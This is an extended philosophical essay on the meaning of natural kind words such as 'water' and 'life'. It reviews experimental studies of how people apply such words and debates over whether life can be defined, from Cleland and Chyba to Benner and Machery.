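The bottom half of the table gives another reason for caution. Between 15% and 25% of participants chose the long answer even when the thing had neither the right structure nor the right appearance. It is hard to think of a sense in which such a liquid is water, so something about the answer itself must have attracted some participants. The look-alike stories may also have encouraged it. In each, scientists report that the thing belongs to a different scientific category but that this makes no difference for any other purpose, which comes close to telling participants that there are two ways to classify it. However, Tobia and colleagues took these stories word for word from another researcher, who did not know what they expected to find.

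In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the long answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For look-alikes, agreement averaged 4.7 with the claim that the thing belongs to the kind and 4.4 with the claim that it does not. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4, and Tobia and colleagues accept that strong agreement with both claims would have been better evidence.

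The same researchers also tested whether the setting affects people's judgments. Of 456 new participants, some read that a town requires approval for any home pool of water, and others read that a university must supply its students with water for a practical science test. Similar rules covered gold and tigers. People were more willing to count the look-alike as the real thing under the town's rule than under the university's. The effect was reliable but small, since the setting accounted for about 4% of the variation in the ratings.

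The same thing happened with a more realistic story about salmon that a laboratory had genetically modified to grow all year round. People were more inclined to call the fish salmon when it was on sale at a farmers' market than when scientists were using it for tests. Both 150 people recruited online and 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale, answered this way, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The example is not clear-cut, though, because the fish presumably descend from salmon and differ from them only in how they grow, so a biologist might well call them salmon in the laboratory too.

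### Other stories, other questions

Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jylkkä reported three further experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), using five familiar kind words. According to Devitt and Porter, they asked participants both to use the words and to judge statements containing them. With stories like Putnam's, people mostly answered as he predicted, treating a look-alike with a different structure as something else.

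The researchers also reversed the story, describing a planet where H2O is a greenish solid that stays solid up to about 800 °C. They concluded from the participants' answers that sharing water's structure is not enough to make a sample water, and that it must also have water's familiar observable features to some extent. Participants also treated membership as a matter of degree, and were more willing to include a new sample the more it resembled the standard ones.

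Devitt and Porter doubt that the greenish lumps show this. In the story, H2O is solid there "for some mysterious reason". If the nature of water causes its familiar behaviour, a participant could reasonably suspect that something that behaves so differently has a different nature, whatever its formula. The participant's reason for denying that the lumps are water would then be their presumed nature, not their colour. Devitt and Porter suggest using animals instead, since everyone knows that an animal's surroundings can affect how it grows. If people refused to call something a tiger after learning that it had a tiger's nature and that an unusual environment had changed its looks, this would count against Putnam.

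Haukioja returned to the question with Jeske Toorman and others in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023). They gave 600 people stories about things that looked like members of a natural kind but had a different underlying structure. They used three types of question set so that the result would not depend on one wording. They did not find the pattern that should appear if 'water' had two extensions, one fixed by appearance and the other by structure. Their results were consistent with the view that underlying nature is the only criterion for whether a natural kind word applies.

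This result is compatible with the one about the greenish lumps because the two sets of stories test different things. A liquid that looks like water but isn't H2O would fail to be water if only structure mattered, but also if water had to have both the right structure and roughly the right appearance. So the 2023 study counts against the idea that looking like water is enough, but it can't show that appearance is irrelevant. Testing that requires a story in which the structure is right and the appearance is wrong.

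The conflict with Tobia and colleagues is harder to resolve, and it probably has a lot to do with how the questions were asked. A choice between 'water' and 'not water' forces people who see two senses to pick one. A statement that mentions two senses may suggest the idea to people who hadn't thought of it. Ratings are also hard to interpret, because a person who gives a middling score to "There's a sense in which it is water" may be thinking of two senses or may regard the liquid as a borderline case, as someone might say that a man of five foot eleven is tall in a way and in a way not. Tobia and colleagues suggest asking people about such a man. 'Tall' seems to have a single sense with a blurred edge, so if people accept the two-sense statement about 'tall', then accepting it about 'water' is weaker evidence for two senses.

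### The catoblepas

Devitt and Porter wanted participants to answer in their own words. They told 80 people that early biologists in the Middle Ages had described an animal called the 'catoblepas', which resembled a bull with a drooping, heavy head, scales on its back and poisonous breath. No such animal ever lived, but in the story, historians have discovered that the biologists had seen wildebeest and misunderstood what they saw. Participants then wrote what textbooks on the history of science should say about the catoblepas.

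If a description determines what "catoblepas" refers to, there were never any catoblepas, but if the word refers to whatever the biologists were looking at, catoblepas are wildebeest and still live in Africa. The story is like that of Jonah, but with a word for a kind instead of a name. Thirty people gave answers that counted against the description theory, and 23 gave answers that supported it. The other 27 answers were unusable, including one that read, in part, that the animals "were actually wildebeasts [sic] so there is no such thing as Catoblepas".

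Devitt and Porter then tried true-or-false questions with new participants. When they asked whether catoblepas were real animals that people had falsely described, 34 out of 38 said 'true'. When they asked a separate group whether it was true that catoblepas did not really exist, 33 out of 40 said 'true'. People tend to agree with whatever a questioner puts to them, but the effect is usually about 10%, which is far too small to explain both majorities. Both groups were also very confident, averaging more than 8 out of 10.

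Next, 62 people judged both statements, one after the other. Of these, 31 gave seemingly contradictory answers, nearly always by accepting both statements. Of another 40 people who saw the statements side by side, 22 chose only the statement that catoblepas existed, 16 chose only the statement that they did not, and 2 chose both.

Some of these contradictions may be only apparent. One participant accurately summarized the story by explaining that the creature "as described did not exist" but was a real animal that people had described wrongly. A person who hears "Catoblepas did not really exist" as "Nothing was like that" can accept both statements without confusion. Devitt and Porter, however, think that many participants were confused. Nobody in the study had met the word 'catoblepas' before, so it had no established meaning in their language, and they had to guess what the experimenters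 meant by it.

A deeper problem with such stories may be that participants simply repeat what the narrator has told them. Toorman and Haukioja raise this suspicion in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*. They rewrote stories that experimenters had used to test proper names, some modelled on Gödel and some on Jonah, for words that ought not to work causally at all. In one, students learn that an instrument called a 'magnometer' measures magnetic fields, but these instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. If a word for a tool covers whatever has a certain function, few people should give the supposedly causal answer. Yet when they tested 1,193 British participants on the original and rewritten stories, ten of the twelve rewritten stories produced a clear majority of such answers. Participants may also have been repeating the narrator in the catoblepas story, where readers are told that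 the animals were in fact wildebeest.

### When speakers move to another planet

These studies concern what a word refers to at a single time. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2022), the philosophers Steffen Koch and Alex Wiegmann examined whether a word's reference can change. They used versions of the Twin Earth story in which speakers keep applying a word such as 'water' or 'salt' to a different substance. Participants tended to think that the word eventually came to refer to the new substance.

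Koch and Wiegmann count this result against Kripke's version of the causal theory, which gives special weight to the first naming. The result fits better with the versions by Devitt and the British philosopher Gareth Evans, in which later contact with samples also matters. It doesn't support the view that appearance decides what 'water' covers, because on that view the word would have covered the look-alike from the start and no switch could have occurred.

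### Two senses, one mixed standard or several sorts of word

The *ambiguity theory* gives 'water' one sense for appearance and another for structure, and so explains the divided answers much as Pietroski would. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend such a theory in *Ambiguous Reference*. They hold that which sense a speaker has in mind depends on the conversation. This explains why a rule about swimming pools and a rule about science tests produce different answers. The theory can also explain why people accept two apparently contradictory statements, since they may charitably take each in the sense that makes it true.

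Devitt and Porter object that a word has two senses only if speakers regularly use it in both. 'Fruit' meets this condition. A botanist counts tomatoes as fruit in the laboratory, but when someone asks whether she puts fruit in her salad, she knows the question is not about tomatoes. It is hard to find the same double use of 'water' among ordinary speakers, because nearly everything in their lives that looks and behaves like water is H2O, so they have never needed to say which sense they mean. Devitt and Porter think chemists may use 'water' in both senses, since they talk about its structure at work and about drinks at home.

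A defender of two senses can answer that some words acquire extra senses by a general rule. Anyone familiar with the two senses of 'book' will understand a new word for a kind of publication in the same two ways, without waiting for two habits to form. Tobia and colleagues suggest that natural kind words may follow a similar rule. This is reasonable, but if English speakers had such a rule, more than 17% of Jylkkä's participants would probably have answered "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no".

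According to the *hybrid theory*, 'water' has one sense, and both appearance and underlying nature contribute to it. This fits the graded judgements in *Reports from Twin Earth* and the reluctance to call greenish lumps water. James Genone and Tania Lombrozo also found that most participants relied on both sorts of information in a 2012 study that used an invented word for a disease, 'tyleritis'. The theory can explain the effect of the setting if the two factors carry different weights on different occasions. Tobia and colleagues compare 'water' with 'healthy'. Orange juice has plenty of vitamins and sugar, and whether people call it healthy may depend on which they have in mind.

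Nichols and colleagues could not see how a single meaning would produce such large swings in use. Devitt and Porter reply that when the two factors conflict, there may be no fact about whether the word applies, so people settle the matter in whichever way the question suggests. But they acknowledge that people settling an open question this way should not be so sure of their answers. I don't expect confidence to be much of a guide, though, since people on both sides of the catoblepas question were so confident.

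Devitt and Porter conclude that no single theory covers all words for kinds. Biologists use 'echidna' for a group of animals with a certain ancestry or inner nature, whatever they look like. They probably use 'predator' for anything that fits the description 'hunts other animals'. Words that matter in both science and cooking, such as 'water' and 'salmon', may be hybrids of the two.

Martí's *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* describes a later test of this idea with 'rice' and 'Rio de Janeiro myrtle', a plant of little practical interest to most people. In one story, a laboratory creates a seed with the taste, look and nutritional content of rice but entirely different genes, and a chef serves it as rice. Most answers fitted the causal-historical theory, but a substantial minority went by the familiar features. Contrary to what Tobia and colleagues would predict, participants relied on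 those features more often when the seed turned up in a botany class than when it turned up in the restaurant. The results for the myrtle supported the causal-historical theory.

This is some evidence that words differ, but it comes from only a few examples so far. Tobia and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect of appearance on 'water', 'gold' and 'tiger', and Braisby and colleagues found none among their seven words. For 'water', a hybrid view in which structure counts for more than appearance fits the results best. It explains why most people deny, in the end, that the look-alike is water, and why they hesitate over H2O that behaves like a rock. It doesn't explain why over half of Tobia's participants chose the two-sense answer, unless that was due in large part to how the answer was worded.

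### Are quick answers evidence about meaning?

Devitt and Martí have both argued that experimenters should find out how people use a word, not ask them what it refers to. People can use a word competently without having opinions about reference, just as they can ride a bicycle without having opinions about balance, and any opinions they do have may be wrong. True-or-false questions partly test use, because someone who marks "This is water" as true is in effect calling it water, but the experimenter has chosen the words. Devitt and Porter therefore prefer to let people write their own sentences. They also recommend familiar words and realistic stories. That would exclude Martian robot cats and also the catoblepas, which Devitt and Porter had used themselves.

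Martí thinks that people's first reactions can mislead even when the questions are about ordinary things. Each year she asks her students, "If we called birds 'pigs', would pigs fly?" About 80% say yes. After some discussion, they see that renaming birds would not make pigs fly, and that they had instead answered whether the sentence "Pigs fly" would then be true. Their first answers therefore don't show that most of them think renaming an animal changes it. Cohnitz and Haukioja similarly think that the corrections people make on reflection are better evidence about meaning than their first answers.

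But a student who spends an hour with a philosopher and then gives up the view that XYZ is water may only have picked up the philosopher's way of talking. The pigs are an easy case because the students can see for themselves where they went wrong. It is less clear that people who call XYZ 'water' have misunderstood anything.

Martí also argues that mixed results do not threaten externalism, because Kripke and Putnam needed to show only that reference does not have to work through a description. Putnam even allowed that one may sometimes call XYZ 'water' "if one is using it as water". This defense holds for externalism as a general view. But Putnam also claimed that the ordinary word 'water' did not apply to XYZ even in 1750, and evidence about how people use the word is relevant to that claim.

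People who have been to school may be unable to give good evidence of how people used 'water' in 1750. Martí points out that a description can mention a hidden nature, as 'the element with atomic number 74' does for tungsten. Someone who has learned that water is H2O may deny that XYZ is water by applying that description, just as a descriptivist would expect. A ten-country comparison by Edouard Machery and others, described by Mazzuca and colleagues, strengthens this worry. More educated participants were more likely to classify by underlying nature, and the difference was most noticeable for a liquid that looked, smelled and tasted like water. Researchers therefore need to test 'water' on people who know no chemistry, or test a word for a kind whose structure no participant knows.

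Martí's last argument is about what people would do. If a friend had severe allergies but could safely eat rice, you would not order her the laboratory seed, however much it tasted like rice. You would also not accept a drip made with XYZ if nobody had tested it in human blood. Martí thinks people take the difference between the substances seriously in such cases, but not in a casual story about a chef.

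People can be cautious about a substance without doubting that its name applies. A sensible patient would refuse a drip made with pond water but would still call the liquid water. Similarly, an allergic friend needs to know whether a seed served in a restaurant will make her ill. Only tests on the seed can show this, and the results would be the same whether or not everyone in the restaurant called it rice.

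## Whether a definition of 'life' must wait for a theory of life

Scientists looking for life on Mars apparently have to know what life is before they can choose what to test for, whereas someone can test a strange seed for allergens without deciding whether to call it rice. Many scientists have therefore tried to define 'life'. Cleland and Chyba think this is the wrong way to find out what life is, and that disputes over the definition will continue as long as biologists lack a general theory of living things.

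### Fire, crystals and mules

In 1970 the astronomer Carl Sagan sorted definitions of 'life' into five types, which appealed to physiology, metabolism, biochemistry, genetics and thermodynamics. By 2011 another author had listed more than a hundred definitions, as Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017) note in *What are definitions of life good for?*

The best-known definitions of life have well-known counterexamples. If something is alive when it takes in material and energy, uses them to keep itself going and gives off waste, then a candle flame is alive. Defining living things as those that become more ordered at the expense of their surroundings would include a growing salt crystal.

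Cleland and Chyba point out that anyone who dismisses a counterexample, such as a flame or a crystal, as unimportant is relying on a further criterion that the definition leaves out. According to *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry observed that many clearly non-living things share the features we see in the form or functioning of a single organism. Evolution happens to populations, so it may be a better way to distinguish living things from non-living ones.

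The most influential definition of this sort came from a panel that NASA convened in the early 1990s: "Life is a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution." The chemist Steven Benner (2010) explains in *Q&A* that the panel used 'self-sustained' to mean only that a living thing must not depend on an intelligent keeper to supply its food.

Mules are a problem for this definition because they are alive, but nearly all of them are sterile and so can't pass anything on to later generations. Some defenders answer that 'life' and 'living entity' need separate definitions, and Cleland and Chyba reply that this needs a better justification than saving the definition from mules. *What Does “the RNA World” Mean to “the Origin of Life”?* (2017) offers one. Darwinian evolution is a change in the form of living things over generations, so no individual undergoes it, and a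 fertile rabbit fails the NASA test too. The paper therefore proposes that a life *form* is something that can evolve, while a living *entity* is a self-sustaining chemical system, which in nature results from evolution. This distinction is reasonable, but it relies mostly on 'self-sustaining' to decide whether a particular thing is alive. A flame is self-sustaining for as long as it has fuel, so only its lack of an evolutionary history would exclude it.

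Other possible exceptions are more speculative. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that the first cells metabolised and reproduced before they had any molecule that could be copied exactly, and so before Darwinian evolution began. Few researchers favour this account of life's origin on Earth, but it might be true of another planet. Explorers might also find organisms that evolve in some other way. Cleland and Chyba think we would be unlikely to call such organisms lifeless just because of a definition.

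### The argument from water

Cleland and Chyba don't conclude that somebody should find a better definition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A definition says what a word means by analysing a concept that people already have.
2. What belongs to a natural kind depends on nature and not on people's concept of it.
3. So if life is a natural kind, analysing the concept of life cannot tell us what life is.
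4. People can discover what a natural kind is only with the help of a suitable theory, as they needed molecular theory to discover what water is.
5. Nobody has such a theory of living things.
6. Therefore, if life is a natural kind, nobody can yet say what it is, and attempts to define it will lead to endless dispute.

The first premise has an exception, which they mention themselves, because a stipulation does not have to analyse anything. But a stipulation won't help someone who wants to know what life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers stipulating that life is "carbon-based reproducing entities". That would exclude silicon-based life by definition, and researchers who wonder whether such life is possible would reject the stipulation.

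The comparison with water explains why Cleland and Chyba expect the dispute to be endless. Before molecular theory, if two people disagreed about whether being tasteless was essential to water, neither could show that the other was wrong. Cleland and Chyba liken the old lists of water's properties to the biochemist Daniel Koshland's definition of life, which has seven "pillars", including a genetic program, a supply of energy and the ability to replace worn-out parts.

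A theory of life would tell us what living things are. The argument's authors do not predict that it would also reveal what 'life' has always meant, because they deny that "water is H2O" gives the everyday meaning of 'water'. Even with such a theory, English speakers might use 'life' as loosely as they use 'water' for what comes out of a tap.

The argument also depends on life being a natural kind. If it is not, Cleland and Chyba say, how we define it will always be "no more than linguistic choice". There would then be no theory to wait for, and biologists could decide whether viruses are alive much as a parliament sets the age of adulthood. In 2002 Cleland and Chyba left open whether life is a natural kind, and even whether a general theory of it is possible.

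### What Viking was looking for

In 1976 NASA landed two Viking spacecraft on Mars with experiments to detect the metabolism of microbes. In one, called Labeled Release, the lander added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil. The soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would have if microbes had been feeding on the nutrients. Harold Klein, who led the biology team, wrote in 1978 that without the results of the other experiments, these data "would almost certainly have been interpreted as presumptive evidence of biology".

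An instrument not intended as a test for life produced the result that did most to change people's minds. It heated soil to as much as 500 °C, analysed the vapours for organic molecules and found none. Cleland and Chyba argue that scientists had in effect switched from a metabolic definition of life to a biochemical one, which requires living things to contain organic molecules.

Researchers later worked out that the instrument could have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. It might also have missed organic matter from meteorites, because oxidation may have turned this matter into compounds that do not easily vaporise.

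A better definition of life would not have corrected the mistake about how sensitive the instrument was. Scientists could also explain the gas chemically, as the product of oxidising compounds in the soil reacting with the nutrients, and they could accept this explanation without defining 'life'. So Viking is not a clear case of scientists being misled by a definition. But the assumption that life must be organic helps to explain why they found the negative result convincing enough to outweigh a positive result from an experiment designed to find life.

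### Only one example of life

In *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life*, Cleland (2019) gives another reason to distrust definitions of life. Biologists generally think that all known organisms descend from a single common ancestor. If so, she argues, bacteria, oaks and elephants together amount to one example of life, and it may not be a typical one. All known organisms make their proteins from much the same twenty or so amino acids, although chemists know of many others. This may be a requirement for life or an accident that every organism inherited. Someone who had only ever come across sea water would have the same trouble deciding whether water has to be salty.

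Cleland also suspects that biologists are using the wrong concepts. Nearly all definitions of life rely on an organism's ability to organise and maintain itself, its ability to reproduce and pass on useful features, or both. She traces these ideas to Aristotle, who took nutrition and reproduction to be the basic functions of life. Physicists made little progress with motion until they gave up Aristotle's concepts and adopted inertia, and she thinks biologists may need a similar change. She may be right, but the age of these ideas doesn't show that they are wrong, and nobody has proposed a biological counterpart of inertia.

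By 2019 her conclusion had become stronger. If life is a natural kind, she says, it is too open-ended for any set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and if it is not, living things have no unity for a universal theory to describe. "Either way", life cannot be defined. This conclusion does not follow in the second case. Bachelors are not a natural kind, and Cleland herself says that the usual definition of 'bachelor' is a pretty good answer to what a bachelor is. If life is not a natural kind either, the 2002 conclusion that people can define it as they choose seems more accurate.

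Cleland also changed her mind about what a theory would provide. In 2002 she and Chyba hoped that biologists might find a precise theoretical identity for life, comparable to "water is H2O". But Cleland (2022), in *Thoughts on Benner's "Life, the Universe, and the Scientific Method"*, denies that chemists have one for water, because even the purest water does not consist only of separate H2O molecules. She thinks we learn what water is from molecular theory's explanation of its behaviour, and that no formula can sum up that explanation. If she is right, a theory of life will not lead to an ideal definition of 'life', so waiting for such a definition would be pointless.

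Knuuttila and Loettgers complain that Cleland puts researchers in a "double bind", because she tells them to look for a theory instead of a definition but also says that one example of life is not enough to base a theory on. They describe a related puzzle in the search for life elsewhere, where scientists need a second example of life to arrive at a general definition but seem to need the definition to recognise a second example.

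Cleland's solution is to search for anomalies that resemble living things in some ways but that scientists cannot comfortably classify as living or non-living. She and the biologist Shelley Copley have also suggested looking on Earth for a "shadow biosphere" of microbes with an unfamiliar biochemistry and perhaps a separate origin. Knuuttila and Loettgers add that synthetic biologists are already building forms of life not found in nature.

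Searching for anomalies seems to solve the puzzle. For thousands of years, prospectors found gold by its colour and weight, which Kripke regarded as provisional guides, and they didn't need to define it first. Astronomers had recorded Uranus several times as a star before William Herschel noticed in 1781 that it looked like a disc. He first took it for a comet, but he didn't have to classify it correctly to see that it needed a closer look. But the method can only find life that resembles ours in some respect that somebody thinks to check.

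### Benner's 'definition-theory'

Benner agrees that a list of features will not tell us what life is. In Benner (2021), *Universal Theory of Life, a debate*, he proposes instead that all and only living systems have a mechanism for reproduction with errors, where the errors are themselves reproducible. He calls this a 'definition-theory' because it belongs to a theory about what is chemically possible. According to the theory, organic matter can acquire the properties we value in living things only by Darwinian evolution. Organic matter supplied with energy but unable to evolve turns into tar.

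This proposal deals well with fire and crystals. Benner says that copying with errors is common in chemistry, from crystallisation to combustion, but that the errors themselves are rarely copied. If you light one candle from another, the size and colour of the new flame depend on its own wick and wax, so it inherits no peculiarities from the old one. Mules are no problem either, because he is defining only 'life', which he distinguishes from the adjective 'alive'.

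Benner also answers a practical objection. Cleland and Chyba had asked how long a spacecraft would have to wait for something on another planet to show that it could evolve, although they accepted that this objection was not decisive. Benner replies that chemists can tell from a molecule's structure whether it could support evolution. The details of a genetic molecule must be able to change without altering its overall physical behaviour. Proteins are bad at this. In sickle cell anaemia, for example, replacing one amino acid makes a soluble protein clump together. In DNA, a repeating electric charge along the backbone dominates the molecule's behaviour whatever its sequence. Benner argues that any genetic molecule that works in water must have such a charge, so a spacecraft could look for one.

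Cleland calls 'definition-theory' an oxymoron. She objects that people have made digital systems that reproduce with heritable errors, which does not fit Benner's view that life is entirely chemical. Benner could add the word 'chemical' to his sentence, but he would then have to say which chemical mechanisms count and why, which would take a much more elaborate theory. She allows that his sentence may be a promising first principle for such a theory, like Lavoisier's discovery in 1783 that water is a compound. Chemists took about forty more years to establish the formula H2O, which Berzelius defended against Dalton's earlier proposal, HO.

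Much of this disagreement is about the word 'definition'. Cleland uses it for an analysis of a concept, while Benner uses it for a claim about the world he is prepared to give up. He says that if explorers met talking beings made of pure energy, "we would instantly revise our definition". He keeps the definition for now because he does not believe such beings could exist. But he admits that he bases this belief on life on Earth, so the problem of having only one example applies to his definition-theory as much as to any other.

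The comparison with Lavoisier supports Benner more than Cleland seems to intend. Chemists said that water was a compound before they had a complete theory, and they could not have built the theory without first making such claims.

### What working definitions are good for

The American philosopher Kelly Smith (2016), in *Life is hard*, calls Cleland's position "definitional pessimism". He argues that philosophers disagree about whether a definition must give necessary and sufficient conditions, so they should not hold biologists to that standard. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects every definition that has an exception. But it doesn't answer Cleland's main complaint, that a definition only describes the concept we already have. A definition that allows exceptions could also do only that.

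Smith also objects to comparing biologists who define life with alchemists who tried to define matter. He thinks the biologists are more like planetary scientists before the discovery of planets around other stars, who knew of only one planetary system but could still search for others. The history supports both sides, because the search succeeded but the one known system was not typical. The first planet found around a star like the Sun, in 1995, was a giant that completes an orbit in about four days, and nothing in our solar system had led astronomers to expect it.

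Smith's practical argument is stronger. Collecting the evidence that pessimists demand will take a long time, and scientists will go on using definitions in the meantime. If philosophers scold them for it, he says, scientists will only stop stating their definitions openly, and bad ones will escape criticism. Viking illustrates this well, though the example comes from Cleland and Chyba. The instrument that found no organic molecules became a test for life, although no one had planned it as one. If someone had proposed that test before the launch, critics could have asked how many bacteria the instrument might miss.

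The philosophers Leonardo Bich and Sara Green defend definitions of life by appeal to laboratory work. According to Knuuttila and Loettgers, Bich and Green treat these definitions as operational, meaning that researchers can build, manipulate and test what a definition describes. Benner makes a similar point about water. Someone who needs to identify water may find its freezing point, boiling point and density more useful than its formula. An operational definition of 'life' could likewise specify what a laboratory's artificial cell has to do for an experiment to succeed. The experimenters could then agree that the experiment had succeeded even if they disagreed about whether the cell was alive.

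Knuuttila and Loettgers think that operational definitions are only one kind, and that much of the criticism wrongly assumes that definitions of life are mainly for sorting the living from the non-living. Some definitions organise research around a theoretical idea. One group of researchers defines life in terms of self-reproducing, autonomous agents, which excludes viruses because they have no metabolism of their own. John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley emphasise collaboration instead, and include viruses because they take part in the metabolism of their hosts. The NASA definition helps chemists, biologists and astronomers work together, because they can all talk about 'self-sustaining' systems even though they understand the term differently. Astronomers use other definitions to work out what signs of life to look for on planets they can't visit. Sara Seager, for example, reasons that since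 all life on Earth produces gases, life elsewhere probably does too.

A definition can do any of these jobs even if it leaves out some living things or includes some non-living ones. But people sometimes need to sort the living from the non-living. An astronomer who detects an unusual gas wants to know whether organisms produced it, and a definition meant only to guide the search can't settle that. If astronomers use such a definition to decide, they may repeat the mistake Viking scientists made about organic molecules.

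Knuuttila and Loettgers also doubt the comparison with water. People who defined water before molecular theory listed what they could see and taste, whereas definitions of life draw on thermodynamics, biochemistry and the theory of evolution. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that dispute is inescapable. Biologists today are more like the chemists who worked between Lavoisier and Berzelius and had part of a theory. Dalton's formula for water was wrong, but chemists could argue about it on grounds other than personal preference, and they eventually agreed on a better one.

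### How much depends on Putnam

Cleland and Chyba took their account of natural kinds partly from Putnam. Cleland (2022), *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’*, credits him and Kripke with showing that nobody can define any natural kind term. Putnam and Kripke did not go that far. They denied that familiar features such as taste and colour define 'water', but they held that water is H2O in every possible situation. Cleland's reason for rejecting "water is H2O" as a definition comes from chemistry, and it counts against their view as well as the definitions she criticises.

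Most of the 2002 argument does not depend on Putnam being right about meaning. Someone who agreed with Locke about 'gold' could still accept that analysing the concept of life will not reveal what makes organisms work as they do. Biologists have to investigate organisms to learn that.

Something like Putnam's account is needed for the further claim that a definition of 'life' could fit everyone's present concept and still be wrong about which things are alive. Suppose descriptivism is true of 'life', and the description speakers have in mind includes Darwinian evolution. Then a creature that did not evolve in that way would not be alive, whatever else scientists discovered about it. Cleland and Chyba say we would be unlikely to accept this. That is a prediction about how people would use the word, and they do not test it. If Cohnitz and Haukioja are right that meaning depends on how speakers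 are disposed to correct themselves, such use is the right kind of evidence.

Putnam's account is also less helpful for 'life' than for 'water', because we have only one example of life. Suppose that 'life' covers whatever has the same underlying nature as the organisms around us. Those organisms all share a common ancestor, a chemistry based on nucleic acids and proteins, an ability to maintain themselves and a history of evolution. If the common ancestor were what mattered, nothing that originated separately on Mars could be alive, and hardly anyone looking for life there would accept that. But the samples alone do not tell us which of the other shared features matters, and we have no contrasting case to help us, as a parent teaching the word "duck" does when they can point to a goose.

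Even a successful theory of life might leave open part of what the word 'life' covers. Cleland and Chyba write that once people understood molecules, they could identify water unambiguously. But chemists knew exactly what heavy water was made of, and that did not settle whether the everyday word 'water' had always covered it. Similarly, a complete theory of living things might explain everything viruses do without settling whether 'life' covers them.

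Cleland accepts that life may turn out to be like jade, which mineralogists found to be two minerals. They stopped using the term, but jewellers kept it. Jan Spacek, who had suggested that astrobiologists should give up the word 'life', asked her what they would do if they found a complex, evolving organic chemistry that did not need water, and what anyone would gain or lose by calling it 'life'. If one theory explained both that chemistry and the organisms on Earth, calling them both 'life' would record a discovery. If no theory did, astrobiologists could describe the chemistry just as fully without the word, and could choose whether to use it.

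## How 'life' is used, and whether living things share one nature

A hidden nature that organisms share could settle whether a strange chemistry on another planet is alive, but only if people use 'life' as Putnam thought they use 'water' and organisms do share such a nature.

### Machery's dilemma

In *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, the philosopher Machery thinks that people who try to define life have never decided which concept they want to define. It might be the everyday concept, which people use to judge that an oak is alive and a table is not, or a scientific concept, like the concept of a molecule. He argues that nobody can define the everyday concept, and that defining the scientific one may be possible but would be pointless.

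Machery's case against defining the everyday concept of life comes from psychology. If people's concept of murder contained a definition such as 'intentional killing', they should take longer to process the word 'murder' than the word 'kill', because they would have to process 'kill' and something more. In 1980 Jerry Fodor and colleagues found no such difference. People also recognise typical members of a category faster than untypical ones, which is hard to explain if they are checking a definition that both satisfy equally well. Most psychologists now think concepts take other forms, such as summaries of typical features, sets of remembered examples or small theories. On these accounts no single feature is necessary for belonging to a category. Machery allows a few exceptions, such as 'bachelor' and 'prime number', but people can state definitions of those words, which nobody can do for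 'life'.

Machery argues that any definition of 'life', even one that nobody has in mind, would fit people's judgements only if we ignored many of them. He adds that there would be many ways to choose which ones to ignore, each giving a different definition.

This is a good argument against analysing the everyday concept of life, although its evidence is about concepts in general and not 'life' in particular. But we can learn little about organisms from it. By the same reasoning, the everyday concept of gold has no definition either, and chemists still found gold's atomic number.

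Machery argues that different scientific disciplines need different definitions of life. Researchers who study the origin of life deal with things simpler than any cell, so they want a permissive definition. People who build digital organisms should want a strict one, because meeting a lax one would not be much of an achievement. Synthetic biologists can watch for evolution in a laboratory, but scientists using a probe on another planet can't wait for it to happen. Each discipline might arrive at a good definition, and Machery sees no neutral way to choose among them. Requiring something to satisfy all the definitions, or at least one, only adds another definition to the list. Everyday use is unlikely to settle the choice, because the definitions will probably agree on every case where everyday use is clear.

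A definition may also leave borderline cases. Machery defines a 'flog' as anything blue and square. The definition is exact in form, but some squares are neither clearly blue nor clearly not blue. The word 'self-sustaining' in NASA's definition of life is probably at least as vague as 'blue'.

One reply is that the disciplines will converge if life is a natural kind. Machery thinks this is far from certain, since nature often allows more than one useful classification. He is right, but he hasn't shown that convergence is unlikely. People with different interests in gold all have reason to classify it by atomic number. To find out whether organisms have anything comparable, we have to investigate organisms, not just list what researchers in each discipline want from a definition.

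Calling definitions of life "pointless" is also too strong. Machery has some sympathy for letting each discipline use its own definition, and such definitions can help people design experiments and judge the results, though they don't show anyone outside the discipline what life is.

The dilemma also overlooks the possibility that biologists use 'life' to refer to the same thing, whatever its nature turns out to be. Machery points out that when one biologist offers a definition and another objects that it excludes mules, they must share some concept of life, or the objection would not bear on the definition. He concludes that they share the everyday concept, since they disagree about the scientific one. But Dalton and Berzelius disagreed about the formula of water without relying on a layman's concept of it. If Putnam is right, they could do so because they both used the word for the same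 stuff, whatever it turned out to be.

### What people think living things have in common

Beisbart and Reuter, in *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?*, studied the everyday concept of life in four experiments. In the first, they asked 102 people to list up to three features that characterize living things or distinguish them from non-living ones. About 47% named growth and nearly as many named breathing, followed by reproduction and nutrition. Only 6% or 14%, depending on the wording, mentioned cells or any other material.

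The results differed when participants were asked different questions. In the second experiment, they estimated what percentage of species have each of ten features. About two thirds answered 100% for cells and for organic matter, compared with about half for growth and reproduction. In the third, participants rated how surprised they would be to learn of a species without a given feature. Beisbart and Reuter use surprise to measure how central a feature is, meaning how much people think a thing's other features depend on it. Cells scored highest, followed by organic matter. Reproduction also scored above the midpoint of the scale, but growth did not.

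These results come from only about half of the people they recruited. In the last three experiments, Beisbart and Reuter kept only participants who answered that at least 90% of species consist of atoms and that at most 10% can do complex mathematics. They wanted people who had understood the questions and had a broadly scientific view of living things. But someone who knows that bacteria consist of atoms is also more likely to remember from school that organisms consist of cells. With everyone included, the results were as follows:

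| Feature | Said that every species has it | Average surprise if a species lacked it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 52% | 5.2 |
| Organic matter | 49% | 4.9 |
| Growth | 44% | 3.8 |
| Reproduction | 41% | 4.4 |
| Nutrition | 41% | 4.4 |
| Evolution | 39% | 4.4 |

Cells still come first in both columns, but their lead over growth in the first column is much smaller. The surprise ratings hold up better, although they may not measure what Beisbart and Reuter want them to. Most people would be surprised to learn of a species of bird without feathers, but they don't think that a bird's other features depend on its feathers. Similarly, someone who learned at school that all organisms consist of cells might be surprised by an exception without thinking that an organism's other features depend on its cells.

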